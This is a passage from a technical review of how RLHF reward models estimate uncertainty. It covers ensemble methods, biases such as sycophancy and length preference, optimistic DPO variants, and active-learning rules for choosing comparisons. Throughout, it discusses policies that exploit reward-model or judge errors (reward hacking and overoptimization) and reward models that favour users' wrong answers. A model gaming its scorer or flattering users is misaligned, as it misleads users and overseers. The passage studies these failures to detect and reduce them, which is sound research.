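- a single linear layer with a Bayesian estimate of its weights, which is more uncertain about answers whose features the training comparisons cover poorly

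The researchers trained these methods on three preference datasets and tested them on a standard benchmark, using a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident errors. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but fell behind the 20 small networks on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

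Most of the methods were reasonably well calibrated, with an average gap of less than 10 percentage points between predicted and actual frequencies. But these tests used a fixed benchmark. Eisenstein and colleagues found unanimous errors on answers that a policy had produced by optimising against the reward model, and the tests included no such answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues recommended methods that account for how far an answer is from the training data. The Bayesian layer does this, but it can measure distance only in the underlying model's features. If a flattering falsehood has much the same features as helpful, true answers in the training data, the layer will measure it as close to that data.

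The labels also limit what a reward model can learn about its uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard training records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. They suggest keeping the degree of preference, which AI labellers can supply by stating their confidence.

### Confident errors in strong reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for known biases. Four were recent and close to the state of the art, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

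| Bias | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Rewrite a correct mathematics solution of about 170 words so that it takes about 480 | The older model favours the longer version. Several newer models penalise it, and more often score a short wrong solution above it. |
| Overconfidence | Put an admission of uncertainty in front of an answer | All five prefer wrong answers without the admission. Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average when the correct answer has one. |
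| Sycophancy | Have the user suggest a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise gets right | The models favour the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. |
| Style | Compare scores with how typical each answer is of ten different language models | Correlations average about 0.1 in size and reach 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. |

The sycophancy result is the clearest case of an error that more knowledge of the subject would not have prevented. Fein and colleagues kept only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested no answer. The same model scored a wrong answer higher because the user had proposed it.

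Fein and colleagues did not measure the models' uncertainty, so their results do not prove that it was low when the models made these errors. The results do suggest which errors an ensemble of these five models would expose. The models' length biases differ in direction, so their scores for long answers should diverge. All five favour confident wording in wrong answers, so they would often disagree only slightly about those answers.

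Sycophancy is harder to judge because the published rates don't show whether the models fail on the same questions. If they failed independently on a common set, all five would favour the user's wrong answer on only about 1% of questions, and disagreement between them would expose nearly all the other failures. If the same persuasive suggestions misled all five, disagreement would expose far fewer failures.

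Reward models also inherit preferences from the language models they start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. It followed up an earlier finding about two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. When these two models scored every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

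The pattern held across 54 prompts of this kind. For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. These differences reversed for prompts about the worst thing ever. The original pretrained models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and found the difference surprisingly durable.

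The same comparisons cannot have taught one model to prefer "Love" and the other to prefer "Freedom", though neither answer is wrong. An ensemble built only on Gemma would probably show little disagreement, so its users would have no sign that the preference came from the base model rather than the labellers. Including both families in the ensemble would reveal the base model's influence.

### Which errors disagreement can reveal

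Members of an ensemble can disagree about an answer only if something that affects its score differs between them. What their disagreement can reveal therefore depends on what the developers varied:

| What differs between members | Errors that disagreement can reveal | Errors likely to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Accidents of one fine-tuning run | Errors that come from the shared pretrained model |
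| Pretraining seed | Accidents of one pretraining run | Shared ways of extrapolating, such as a growing reward for length or lists |
| Base model family | Preferences specific to one family, such as "Love" over "Freedom" | Biases common to the families, such as a preference for confident wording |
| Labellers | Mistakes specific to one group of labellers | Mistakes that all the groups make |

The experiments above support the first three rows. The last row follows from the same reasoning, but none of them tested it.

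Errors in the right-hand column can still show up outside the reward models' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the trained policy's outputs with the comparison data and found lists in half of the chat answers, without estimating uncertainty. Such a change does not prove that the answers are worse, but developers can use it to choose which ones to send to a labeller. By the time it appears, the policy has already started to exploit the error. To catch the error earlier, developers would have to get answers with unusually high scores labelled even when every member of the ensemble agrees.

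## Where do optimistic training methods for language models send the policy?

Developers can use an ensemble to estimate uncertainty, but the estimate misses errors that all the members share. In 2024, three research groups independently proposed ways to be optimistic without estimating uncertainty. They changed the formula used to fit a language model to labelled comparisons, so that the model favours answers that could still be very good, given the labels so far. All three build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

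### Direct preference optimization

The KL-penalised training objective has the exact solution $\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Every policy is therefore the exact solution for some reward, known as its implicit reward. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and the usual loss for fitting a reward model becomes a loss for the policy itself:

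$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum \log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

The sum runs over all comparisons, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one.

Online DPO repeats this in rounds. The current policy generates pairs of answers, a labeller picks the better one in each pair, and training refits the policy to all the comparisons so far. There is no separate reward model, but the policy can still exploit the labeller. If the labeller is itself a model, each round trains the policy towards that model's preferences, including its mistakes.

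Online DPO explores only by chance. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can be extremely slow. Their example has only two possible answers, and the reference policy almost never gives the better one. Until the policy produces that answer, no label can show that it is better. Every policy that online DPO produces in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable value, with a probability that doesn't shrink as $\beta$ gets smaller. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

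### The optimistic objective

Let $\ell(r)$ be the ordinary loss for fitting a reward $r$ to the comparisons, and let $J^*(r)$ be the highest KL-penalised value that any policy could reach if $r$ were true. The optimistic methods share one basic form:

$$\min_r\; \ell(r) - \alpha J^*(r)$$

The first term penalises scores that contradict the labels, but it does not limit the score of an answer that appears in no comparison. The second term favours rewards that give a high value, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly.

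The best value works out to $\beta\log Z(x)$, averaged over prompts. This creates a difficulty, because adding 100 to every score changes no prediction but raises $J^*$ by 100. Cen and colleagues, whose method is Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO), remove this freedom by choosing a calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ and requiring its answers to have an average reward of zero. The equation for the implicit reward says that $\beta\log Z(x) = r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for every answer $y$. Averaging both sides over the calibration policy's answers makes the reward term vanish:

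$$J^*(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here and below, the average also runs over prompts. Only $\log\pi$ depends on the policy that training can change, so the whole objective reduces to DPO with one extra term:

$$\min_\pi\; L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

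The extra term lowers the probability of the calibration policy's answers, so the probability of other answers must rise. The DPO loss penalizes shifting probability to answers that labellers have rejected, so it can move most freely to answers with few or no comparisons.

For a fixed dataset, Cen and colleagues change the plus sign to a minus, so the term keeps the calibration answers likely. They prove that this version picks the policy with the best worst-case value across rewards that fit the data reasonably well. If the calibration answers are the preferred answers in the dataset, the term trains the policy to imitate them.

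A small invented case shows how one formula can do both jobs. Suppose there are two answers, a familiar one and a new one. The calibration policy always gives the familiar answer, which fixes its score at 0. The reference policy gives both equally often, and $\beta = 1$. If the new answer has won $w$ of $n$ comparisons, the trained policy gives it with probability $w/(n-\alpha)$ under the plus sign and $w/(n+\alpha)$ under the minus sign. With $\alpha = 0.5$:

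| Wins for the new answer | Minus sign | Plain DPO | Plus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 66.7% | 75% | 85.7% |
| 30 of 40 | 74.1% | 75% | 75.9% |
| 300 of 400 | 74.9% | 75% | 75.1% |

The difference between the columns shrinks as labels arrive, much as an uncertainty bonus would, although nobody has calculated an uncertainty. If the three early wins were luck, the plus sign makes the policy exploit the resulting mistake more, but also gives the labeller more chances to correct it. If labelling stops after four comparisons, the policy stays at 85.7%.

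In the theory, $\alpha$ grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the optimism does not fade this quickly. Cen and colleagues prove that online regret also grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. But the bound contains the factor $e^{2C + C/\beta}$, where $C$ limits the size of the weights. With $C = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 163,000, so the bound gives little information about a training run of realistic length.

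### Exploring away from the reference, or towards rare answers

Xie and colleagues derive nearly the same formula differently in their method, XPO. In each round, XPO draws one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy, collects a label, and adds $\alpha\log\pi$ for the reference policy's answer to the DPO loss. In effect, it uses the reference policy for calibration. They describe XPO as a one-line change to the code for online DPO.

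Their guarantee depends on how well the best possible mixture of answers could cover everything the candidate policies might do, rather than on how well the reference policy covers good answers. This can be a much weaker requirement. The bound avoids the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$, but it still grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. It also assumes the best policy is among the candidates.

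*Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) introduced the third method, SELM, which measures the hoped-for reward relative to an answer from the reference policy. The same substitution again leaves a term that lowers the probability of the reference policy's answers.

None of these terms specifies where the policy should go instead. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-Based Exploration*, make the destination explicit. They start from the upper confidence bound for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. When every answer has a feature of its own, the bonus becomes the familiar visit-count bonus, and their method, COPO, maximises

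$$-L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right]$$

where $N(x,y)$ counts earlier appearances of the answer and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The policy gains by producing answers with low counts.

Long answers almost never repeat exactly, so COPO uses random coin flips to estimate the counts. Each time an answer appears, COPO attaches a list of random labels to it, each $+1$ or $-1$, and trains a small network to predict them. After $m$ appearances, the best prediction for each label is the average of $m$ coin flips, and the square of that average has expected value $1/m$. After four appearances, the squared outputs average about 1/4, and the square root of that average gives a bonus of about 1/2.

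The small network's only input is a frozen language model's internal features for an answer. Two answers with similar features therefore share a count, which makes the estimate usable for text. But a bad answer with the same features as many good ones will also count as familiar and receive little bonus.

### A bonus that cancels out

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* shows how much depends on the calibration step. Without it, the bonus $J^*$ has no effect on the policy under the usual KL penalty. The proof expresses the reward through the policy, as DPO does, and drops the constant $Z(x)$. For a single prompt, the bonus is then

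$$J^* = \beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \beta\log\sum_y\pi(y) = \beta\log 1 = 0$$

for every possible policy. Take two answers that the reference policy gives equally often. A policy that splits them 90 to 10 has probability ratios of 1.8 and 0.2, while an even split has ratios of 1 and 1. Both pairs average to 1, so both policies receive the same bonus. In terms of rewards, training can increase $J^*$ by raising every score equally, which makes no answer more likely.

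Other penalties give a worse result. If the KL divergence runs in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the new one, the bonus becomes the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference policy's answers. In the same example, this is 0 for the even split and about −0.51 for the 90–10 split. The bonus is highest when the policy equals the reference policy, so it pulls the policy back towards answers that were already common. The paper proves this for a broad family of penalties. Its abstract describes the same pull for KL penalties in general, but for the standard KL penalty the proof shows only that the bonus has no effect.

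As implemented, VPO, XPO and SELM avoid the problem shown in the proof because each departs from the bare formula in a way that leaves a working term. The paper classes all three implementations as optimistic under its own definition, but it objects to VPO's shortcut of using rejected answers for calibration. The theory requires calibration answers with an average reward of zero, which rejected answers may not have.

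The paper's replacement, GEB, defines optimism as pushing harder towards answers that earlier policies rarely sampled. In practice, it uses low probability under the reference policy as a proxy for how rarely an answer was sampled. One version subtracts a multiple of the policy's own probability for answers drawn from the reference policy, which also moves probability away from familiar answers. The developers apply it only to rejected answers, so that it doesn't suppress the preferred ones too.

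Like other novelty bonuses, GEB rewards rarity, which is not the same as uncertainty. It would push the policy towards a rare answer that the labels already show is bad, and away from a common, flattering one whose value is still uncertain given the labels.

### Comparisons that teach nothing

A bonus that works as intended can still fail to expose reward errors if the labeller sees the wrong pairs of answers. In an ordinary bandit, trying an overrated option reveals its payoff, but a comparison reveals only the difference in reward between two answers, so an error that inflates both scores equally remains hidden. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) uses this to prove that earlier methods can suffer linear regret for exponentially many rounds.

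Their example for VPO has three answers. A is worth 1, while B and C are worth 0. The reference policy gives all three equally often, and in the simplest version the calibration policy always gives A. In the first round, there is a 4/9 chance that neither sampled answer is A. The labeller then compares B with C, or one of them with itself, which gives no information about A.

Nothing now constrains how the optimistic fit scores B and C relative to A. It gives A the lowest possible reward and raises the better-looking of B and C to the maximum, $r_{\max}$, because this makes the best achievable value as high as possible. The next policy therefore produces A with probability at most $1/(2+e^{r_{\max}/\beta})$. VPO draws both answers from this policy, so the labeller almost certainly sees B and C again, and comparing them cannot reveal that both are overrated.

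With $r_{\max}/\beta = 10$, the policy gives A less than once in 22,000 answers. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least half a point below the best achievable value for about 11,000 rounds. The result holds for every positive $\alpha$, so changing the optimism setting would not remove the problem. Labels arrive in every round but never reveal the error that the policy keeps exploiting.

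XPO and SELM avoid this problem by comparing the policy's answer with one from the reference policy, but Li and Yan construct another example for that kind of sampling. Suppose three answers are worth 0, 8 and 10, and the reference policy gives the worthless one 99.98% of the time. The 8-point and 10-point answers each beat it in more than 99.9% of comparisons. If they win every comparison, the optimistic fit gives them the same top score. With a small $\beta$, the policy then splits its answers between them and scores about one point less on average than if it always gave the best answer.

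In this example, the failure has at least a 1/64 chance of lasting 10,000 rounds. Li and Yan's general bound guarantees a loss of only 0.01 because it covers every $\beta$ up to 1.

Li and Yan's remedy is to calibrate against the previous round's policy and compare one of its answers with one from the current policy. The baseline then improves along with the policy, and each comparison tests the difference that the next update relies on. For a bandit without prompts, regret grows roughly as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ over $T$ rounds, or about $T^{0.52}$ when $\beta = 0.1$, with no exponential factors. They report no experiments.

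The algorithm behind Wu and colleagues' logarithmic regret bound pairs the current and previous policies in the same way. They note that calculating its bonus requires solving a difficult optimisation problem in every round, and they propose an alternative that avoids this.

### Who supplied the labels and who judged the results

In nearly all the chat experiments, a frozen model supplied the labels. PairRM, a model that ranks answers, has only 0.4 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers. Its length-controlled score adjusts for GPT-4's preference for long answers. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard also use a language model as judge.

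| Method and task | Source of training labels | Judge of final outputs | Same source? | Overoptimization measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPO with minus sign, science questions | Known correct answers | Known correct answers | Yes | Yes |
| VPO with plus sign, summaries | PaLM 2-XS | Not named in the main text | Unclear | No |
| VPO with plus sign, chat | PairRM | AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench | No | No |
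| XPO, chat | Preference model with 8 billion parameters | AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard, academic tests | No | No |
| SELM, chat, in Bai and colleagues' comparison | PairRM | AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench, academic tests | No | No |
| COPO, chat | PairRM | AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench, academic tests | No | No |
| GEB, held-out chat prompts | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a reward model | Probably the same model, since the paper names no other | Probably | No |
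| GEB, outside tests | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, known answers in mathematics | No | No |
| GEB, hard mathematics problems | Program that checks answers | Share of problems solved | Both test correctness | No |

The only experiment that measured overoptimization used VPO with the pessimistic sign. Cen and colleagues trained three language models on multiple-choice science questions, pairing each correct answer with each wrong one. Plain DPO lost a lot of accuracy after about 1,000 training steps and kept getting worse, while VPO's accuracy held steady. This supports pessimism for fixed data, in line with the theory, but the experiment did not test an optimistic bonus.

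Evidence that optimism improves chat answers is mixed. After three rounds, XPO won 29.4% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 27.3% for online DPO. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, which is more than XPO's 2.1-point lead. In Cen and colleagues' chat experiment, VPO and DPO both finished at 22.2%.

Bai and colleagues report larger gains. On Zephyr-7B, COPO scored 26.9%, compared with 24.3% for SELM and 22.2% for DPO. On Llama-3-8B, COPO scored 35.5%, SELM 34.7% and DPO 33.2%, but SELM scored highest when the benchmark did not adjust for length.

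The GEB experiments compared the three older methods under the standard KL penalty. On held-out prompts, each beat DPO with one of two starting models and lost to it with the other. GEB's versions beat DPO with both, by roughly 1 to 3 points in win rate, and most of the differences were statistically significant over five runs. But the model that supplied the training labels probably also judged these comparisons, so the win rates may partly reflect how well the policies fit that model's preferences.

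The mathematics experiment is stronger evidence that optimistic training can find good answers that ordinary sampling misses. The researchers removed the problems that the starting model could solve within two attempts, leaving about 12,000. A program labeled the answers by checking them. Such a program can have loopholes too, but it does not reward confident wording or flattery. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained with DPO solved an average of 56.9% of test problems across three benchmarks, and those trained with versions of GEB solved 62% to 63%.

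In the last round, GEB's answers were less probable under the reference policy than DPO's, as intended. Their variety of words and phrases hardly changed, and GPT-4 rated them about as coherent as DPO's. So the bonus seems to have moved the policy a modest distance, to less common but still sensible answers.

COPO's bonus may have led the policy somewhere unhelpful. On Zephyr, COPO's answers grew about 5% longer in the last round, and its length-controlled win rate fell. Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus encouraged longer answers because they looked novel. The evidence for this is weak, since plain DPO's answers had grown almost as long without a bonus, and COPO's answers on Llama-3 got slightly shorter from round to round.

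These experiments cannot show whether optimism makes a policy exploit its scorer more or less. None of the online experiments tracked both the labeller's score and a more trusted score during training. A higher average win rate could hide a growing number of answers that the labeller overrates. GPT-4 could also share some of the labeller's errors, such as a preference for confident wording.

Fresh labels from a frozen labeller model can correct the policy's mistakes about what the labeller prefers, but not the labeller's own mistakes. If optimism helps the policy learn the labeller's preferences faster, the policy may also learn its errors faster. To test this, researchers could repeat the set-up of Gao and colleagues with a small reward model as the labeller and a much larger one as the gold standard. They would train policies with and without the bonus and compare their gold rewards at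 equal proxy rewards.

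## Does asking people about uncertain answers produce a better reward model?

Developers can also use uncertainty only to choose which answers a labeller sees, without changing the policy's reward. This is called active learning, and its main aim, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is to reduce epistemic uncertainty quickly. In most recent versions, the policy samples several answers to a prompt, an ensemble scores them, and a rule picks two for comparison. The rule can choose only among answers the policy has produced, so it is unlikely to find a failure that the policy almost never samples.

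### Two rules for picking a pair

Thompson sampling (1933) picks one member of the ensemble at random, treats its scores as correct and chooses the answer it scores highest. An answer's chance of being chosen is therefore the share of members that rate it best. The choices vary early on, when the members disagree, and settle on the answers that look best as labels bring the members into agreement. Comparisons need two answers, so *double* Thompson sampling keeps drawing members until one picks a different answer.

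The other common rule, often called infomax, ignores which answers look good and picks the pair for which the members' predicted preferences vary most.

An invented example with two ensemble members and four answers separates the two rules:

| Answer | Member 1's score | Member 2's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | −1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | −1 |

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the differences between scores into predictions:

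| Pair | Member 1's prediction for the first answer | Member 2's prediction | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73% | 27% | 50% | 0.053 |
| C and D | 12% | 88% | 50% | 0.145 |
| A and C | 98% | 73% | 86% | 0.016 |
| A and D | 88% | 95% | 92% | 0.001 |

Infomax picks C and D, although both members already rank them as the two worst answers. Double Thompson sampling picks A and B, the two that might be best. A rule based only on the average prediction could not choose between these pairs.

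Suppose there is also an answer E that is really worth 0 but that both members score at 5. Infomax still picks C and D, because both members predict with high confidence that E beats everything else. Double Thompson sampling picks E first whichever member it draws. Further draws also return E, so after a fixed number of attempts the usual version picks the second answer at random. Every query therefore includes E until labels lower its score.

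Infomax can miss an overrated answer even when the ensemble members disagree about its score, because it selects pairs whose order they disagree on and is barely affected by disagreement about the size of the gap. If two members score E at 8 and 14, an uncertainty penalty would be large. But both members still give E a more than 99% chance of beating A, so the variance of that prediction is close to zero.

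### Early results

Christiano and colleagues used the variance rule in their robot and Atari experiments, with mixed results. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a later dissertation, tested several explanations and found that the advantage over random queries depended strongly on the environment and the task. In 2022, Gleave and Irving found no advantage with language models.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large gain with language models. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 answers, and an ensemble of ten small networks on top of the same model scored them. The labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and fitted to human comparisons. The researchers never trained the policy. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 100 new answers,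 then used the simulator to measure how often that answer would be preferred to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. This is a fairly direct test for overrated answers, because an answer the reward model overrates is likely to be picked and then lose the comparison.

Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth as many labels to match a reward model trained on 30,000 randomly chosen pairs. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. The researchers attribute this to Infomax selecting answers even when earlier labels had already shown them to be poor. The best rule they tried without an uncertainty estimate tended to pick answers with high predicted rewards, and it also did worse than double Thompson sampling.

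Which of the two rules is better depends partly on whether the labelled answers themselves need to be good. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a chatbot that asks its users to compare answers, both of which should be good, from a project that pays annotators, where bad answers do no harm. Double Thompson sampling suits the first case, though a policy learns little from two equally good answers. For the second, the paper chooses one answer by Thompson sampling and pairs it with the answer for which the predicted preference varies most. On a summarisation task, this combination produced a better final policy than infomax, which in turn did better than double Thompson sampling.

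The full method matched ordinary online training with a half to a fifth of the labels. Not all of this saving comes from better queries, because the policy also trained on extra comparisons scored by randomly chosen ensemble members. Those comparisons push the policy towards answers that at least one member scores highly, which makes the method partly optimistic.

### A tenfold saving in labels

The largest reported gain comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. A simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback supplied one label per prompt. The researchers compared four ways of collecting and using the labels:

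| Version | Policy that writes the answers | Answers sent for labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy throughout | Two random answers |
| Periodic | A newly trained policy after every 25,600 labels | Two random answers |
| Online | The current policy, updated after every 64 labels | Two of 16 answers, picked at random |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy, updated after every 64 labels | The two of 16 answers whose predicted preference varies most |

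The last version estimates uncertainty with 100 small networks, or heads, on top of the reward model, which add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each head adds a fixed random network to a trainable one, which helps keep the heads from converging on the same scores. A separate head produces the single reward estimate used to train the policy, so the policy gets no extra reward for uncertain answers.

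Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability that the simulator prefers the trained policy's answer to one from the starting policy.

This tenfold saving comes from both online updating and better queries. The periodic and online versions did much better than offline training without using uncertainty, and information-directed exploration improved on them further. Asghari and colleagues plot the versions separately but quantify only the total saving.

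The comparison between the last two versions is the better test of uncertainty. Both sample 16 answers, update equally often and use almost the same training procedure, so the main difference is which pair the labeller sees. But the policy also trains on that pair, using the reward model's scores, so some of the gain may come from training the policy on more varied answers rather than from a more accurate reward model. The gap between offline and online training is harder to interpret because online training also lets the policy learn from the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 answers, while the offline policy learns from random pairs.

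Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels would eventually do the work of a billion. This 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of the offline and information-directed versions, where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each version. Reaching a billion offline labels means extending that curve 5,000-fold beyond the 200,000 in the experiment. Taken together, the measured and projected savings imply that every tenfold increase in well-chosen labels is worth about a 150-fold increase in offline ones, and that this continues over the whole range.

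### Why earlier online runs collapsed

In earlier online algorithms, performance rose for a while and then fell sharply, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". Stopping before the fall or lowering the learning rate avoided the worst of it, but both gave a worse final policy. Their own solution is a small constant. For an answer $y$ compared with $y'$, the policy update multiplies the change that would make $y$ more likely by

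$$p(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's predicted preference. Suppose the reward model prefers one answer by 70% to 30%. Without $\epsilon$, the two answers receive signals of +0.2 and −0.2. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, an invented value, they receive +0.25 and −0.15. The policy still learns which answer is better, but it is pushed more strongly towards the winner than away from the loser.

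Asghari and colleagues do not explain the collapse. One plausible cause is that making an answer less likely does not determine which answers become more likely. Repeatedly pushing the policy away from losing answers could therefore move probability to text that nobody has compared. The constant changes neither the labels nor the way the reward model is fitted, so its success suggests that the policy update at least partly caused the collapse. The earlier algorithms collapsed while new labels were still arriving, so frequent labelling does not by itself keep a policy from getting worse.

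### What the simulator could not reveal

The simulator that labelled the answers also graded the final policies. Its grades can still reveal mistakes in the smaller reward model, since a policy that exploited them would lose comparisons. But they cannot reveal the simulator's own mistakes, just as the frozen models that labelled answers for the optimistic methods cannot reveal theirs. Here, a policy that learns the simulator's mistakes even receives a higher win rate. The same is true of Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments.

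One published example shows an improvement that anyone can check. The problem asked how far a person walked if going at 14 km/h instead of 10 km/h would have taken them 20 km further. The offline policy made an algebra mistake and rejected all four suggested answers, while the policy trained with information-directed exploration correctly answered 50 km. However, a single example chosen by the researchers is weak evidence of how often this happens.

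*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used several judges to train models with up to 7 billion parameters by online DPO. It measured win rate, as well as accuracy on seven standard benchmarks that did not depend on the judges. With a weak judge based on DeBERTa, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by over 10 percentage points. Training kept collecting new labels, but they came from a judge that the policy could exploit.

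Active selection barely improved win rate over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in the weakest model, Gemma-2B. With the DeBERTa judge, that model's accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points under random selection but only 0.4 points under active selection. The drop under random selection varied greatly between runs.

This null result is limited evidence about ensembles, because the selection rule doesn't measure whether several models disagree. It first takes the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable, and then the pairs with the *largest* gap in implicit reward, where the policy already strongly favours one answer. A more conventional rule also gave only a modest gain in simulated control tasks, where *LEMUR* (2026) compared random queries with the most uncertain ones from a pool ten times as large. Showing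 the labeller more behaviour in each query mattered more.

### Informative pairs can be easy ones

The rules that find good answers do not necessarily produce good training data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 30 language models of very different sizes and used an ensemble to choose two answers per prompt. The large model Qwen 3 235B scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. The researchers then used each resulting dataset to train a fresh reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, and to train a policy with DPO.

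They proposed two rules meant to pick pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling takes the best answer according to one random draw of the scores and the worst according to another. DeltaUCB takes the pair in which one answer could beat the other by the most, given the uncertainty in both scores.

| Rule | Mean score of preferred answer | Mean score of rejected answer | Reward model's gain | Policy's mean gain |
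|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Double reverse Thompson | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.339 | 0.120 |

Double Thompson sampling found excellent answers but paired them with others almost as good, and the reward model trained on those pairs was worse than one trained on random pairs. Infomax mostly picked answers from small, older models, whose quality was erratic and therefore hard to predict. Infomax's advantage over random pairs is less than 0.02, the threshold that Melikidze and colleagues use for a significant difference between reward models.

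The two new rules were clearly better for training policies, and 5,000 to 10,000 of their comparisons improved policies more than 60,000 random ones did. Their advantage for reward models is less secure. Across five random seeds for the selection, the reward models' average gains were 0.277 for double reverse Thompson sampling and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 0.278 in the table for random pairs. The policies' gains held up much better, at 0.114 and 0.101.

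Double Thompson sampling did poorly on RewardBench 2 but well in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, which used a different task. Their reward model had to pick the best of 100 answers from one language model, so learning to distinguish good answers from slightly better ones was useful. RewardBench 2 tests many kinds of comparison, and random pairs cover more of them.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

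A developer can also consult a stronger judge while training the policy. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model on about 6,800 human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. The small model also estimates how far each pair is from its training data. When this distance is large, the system replaces the small model's prediction with a judgment from DeepSeek-R1, a much slower reasoning model. The system does not consult DeepSeek-R1 just because the predicted preference is close to 50%, since a stronger judge cannot settle a difference of taste.

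To check whether the uncertainty estimate was useful, the researchers sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. With about 43% of pairs sent, the accuracies were:

| Benchmark | Small model alone | Random pairs sent | Uncertain pairs sent | All pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 44.9% | 59.1% | 65.3% | 78.9% |

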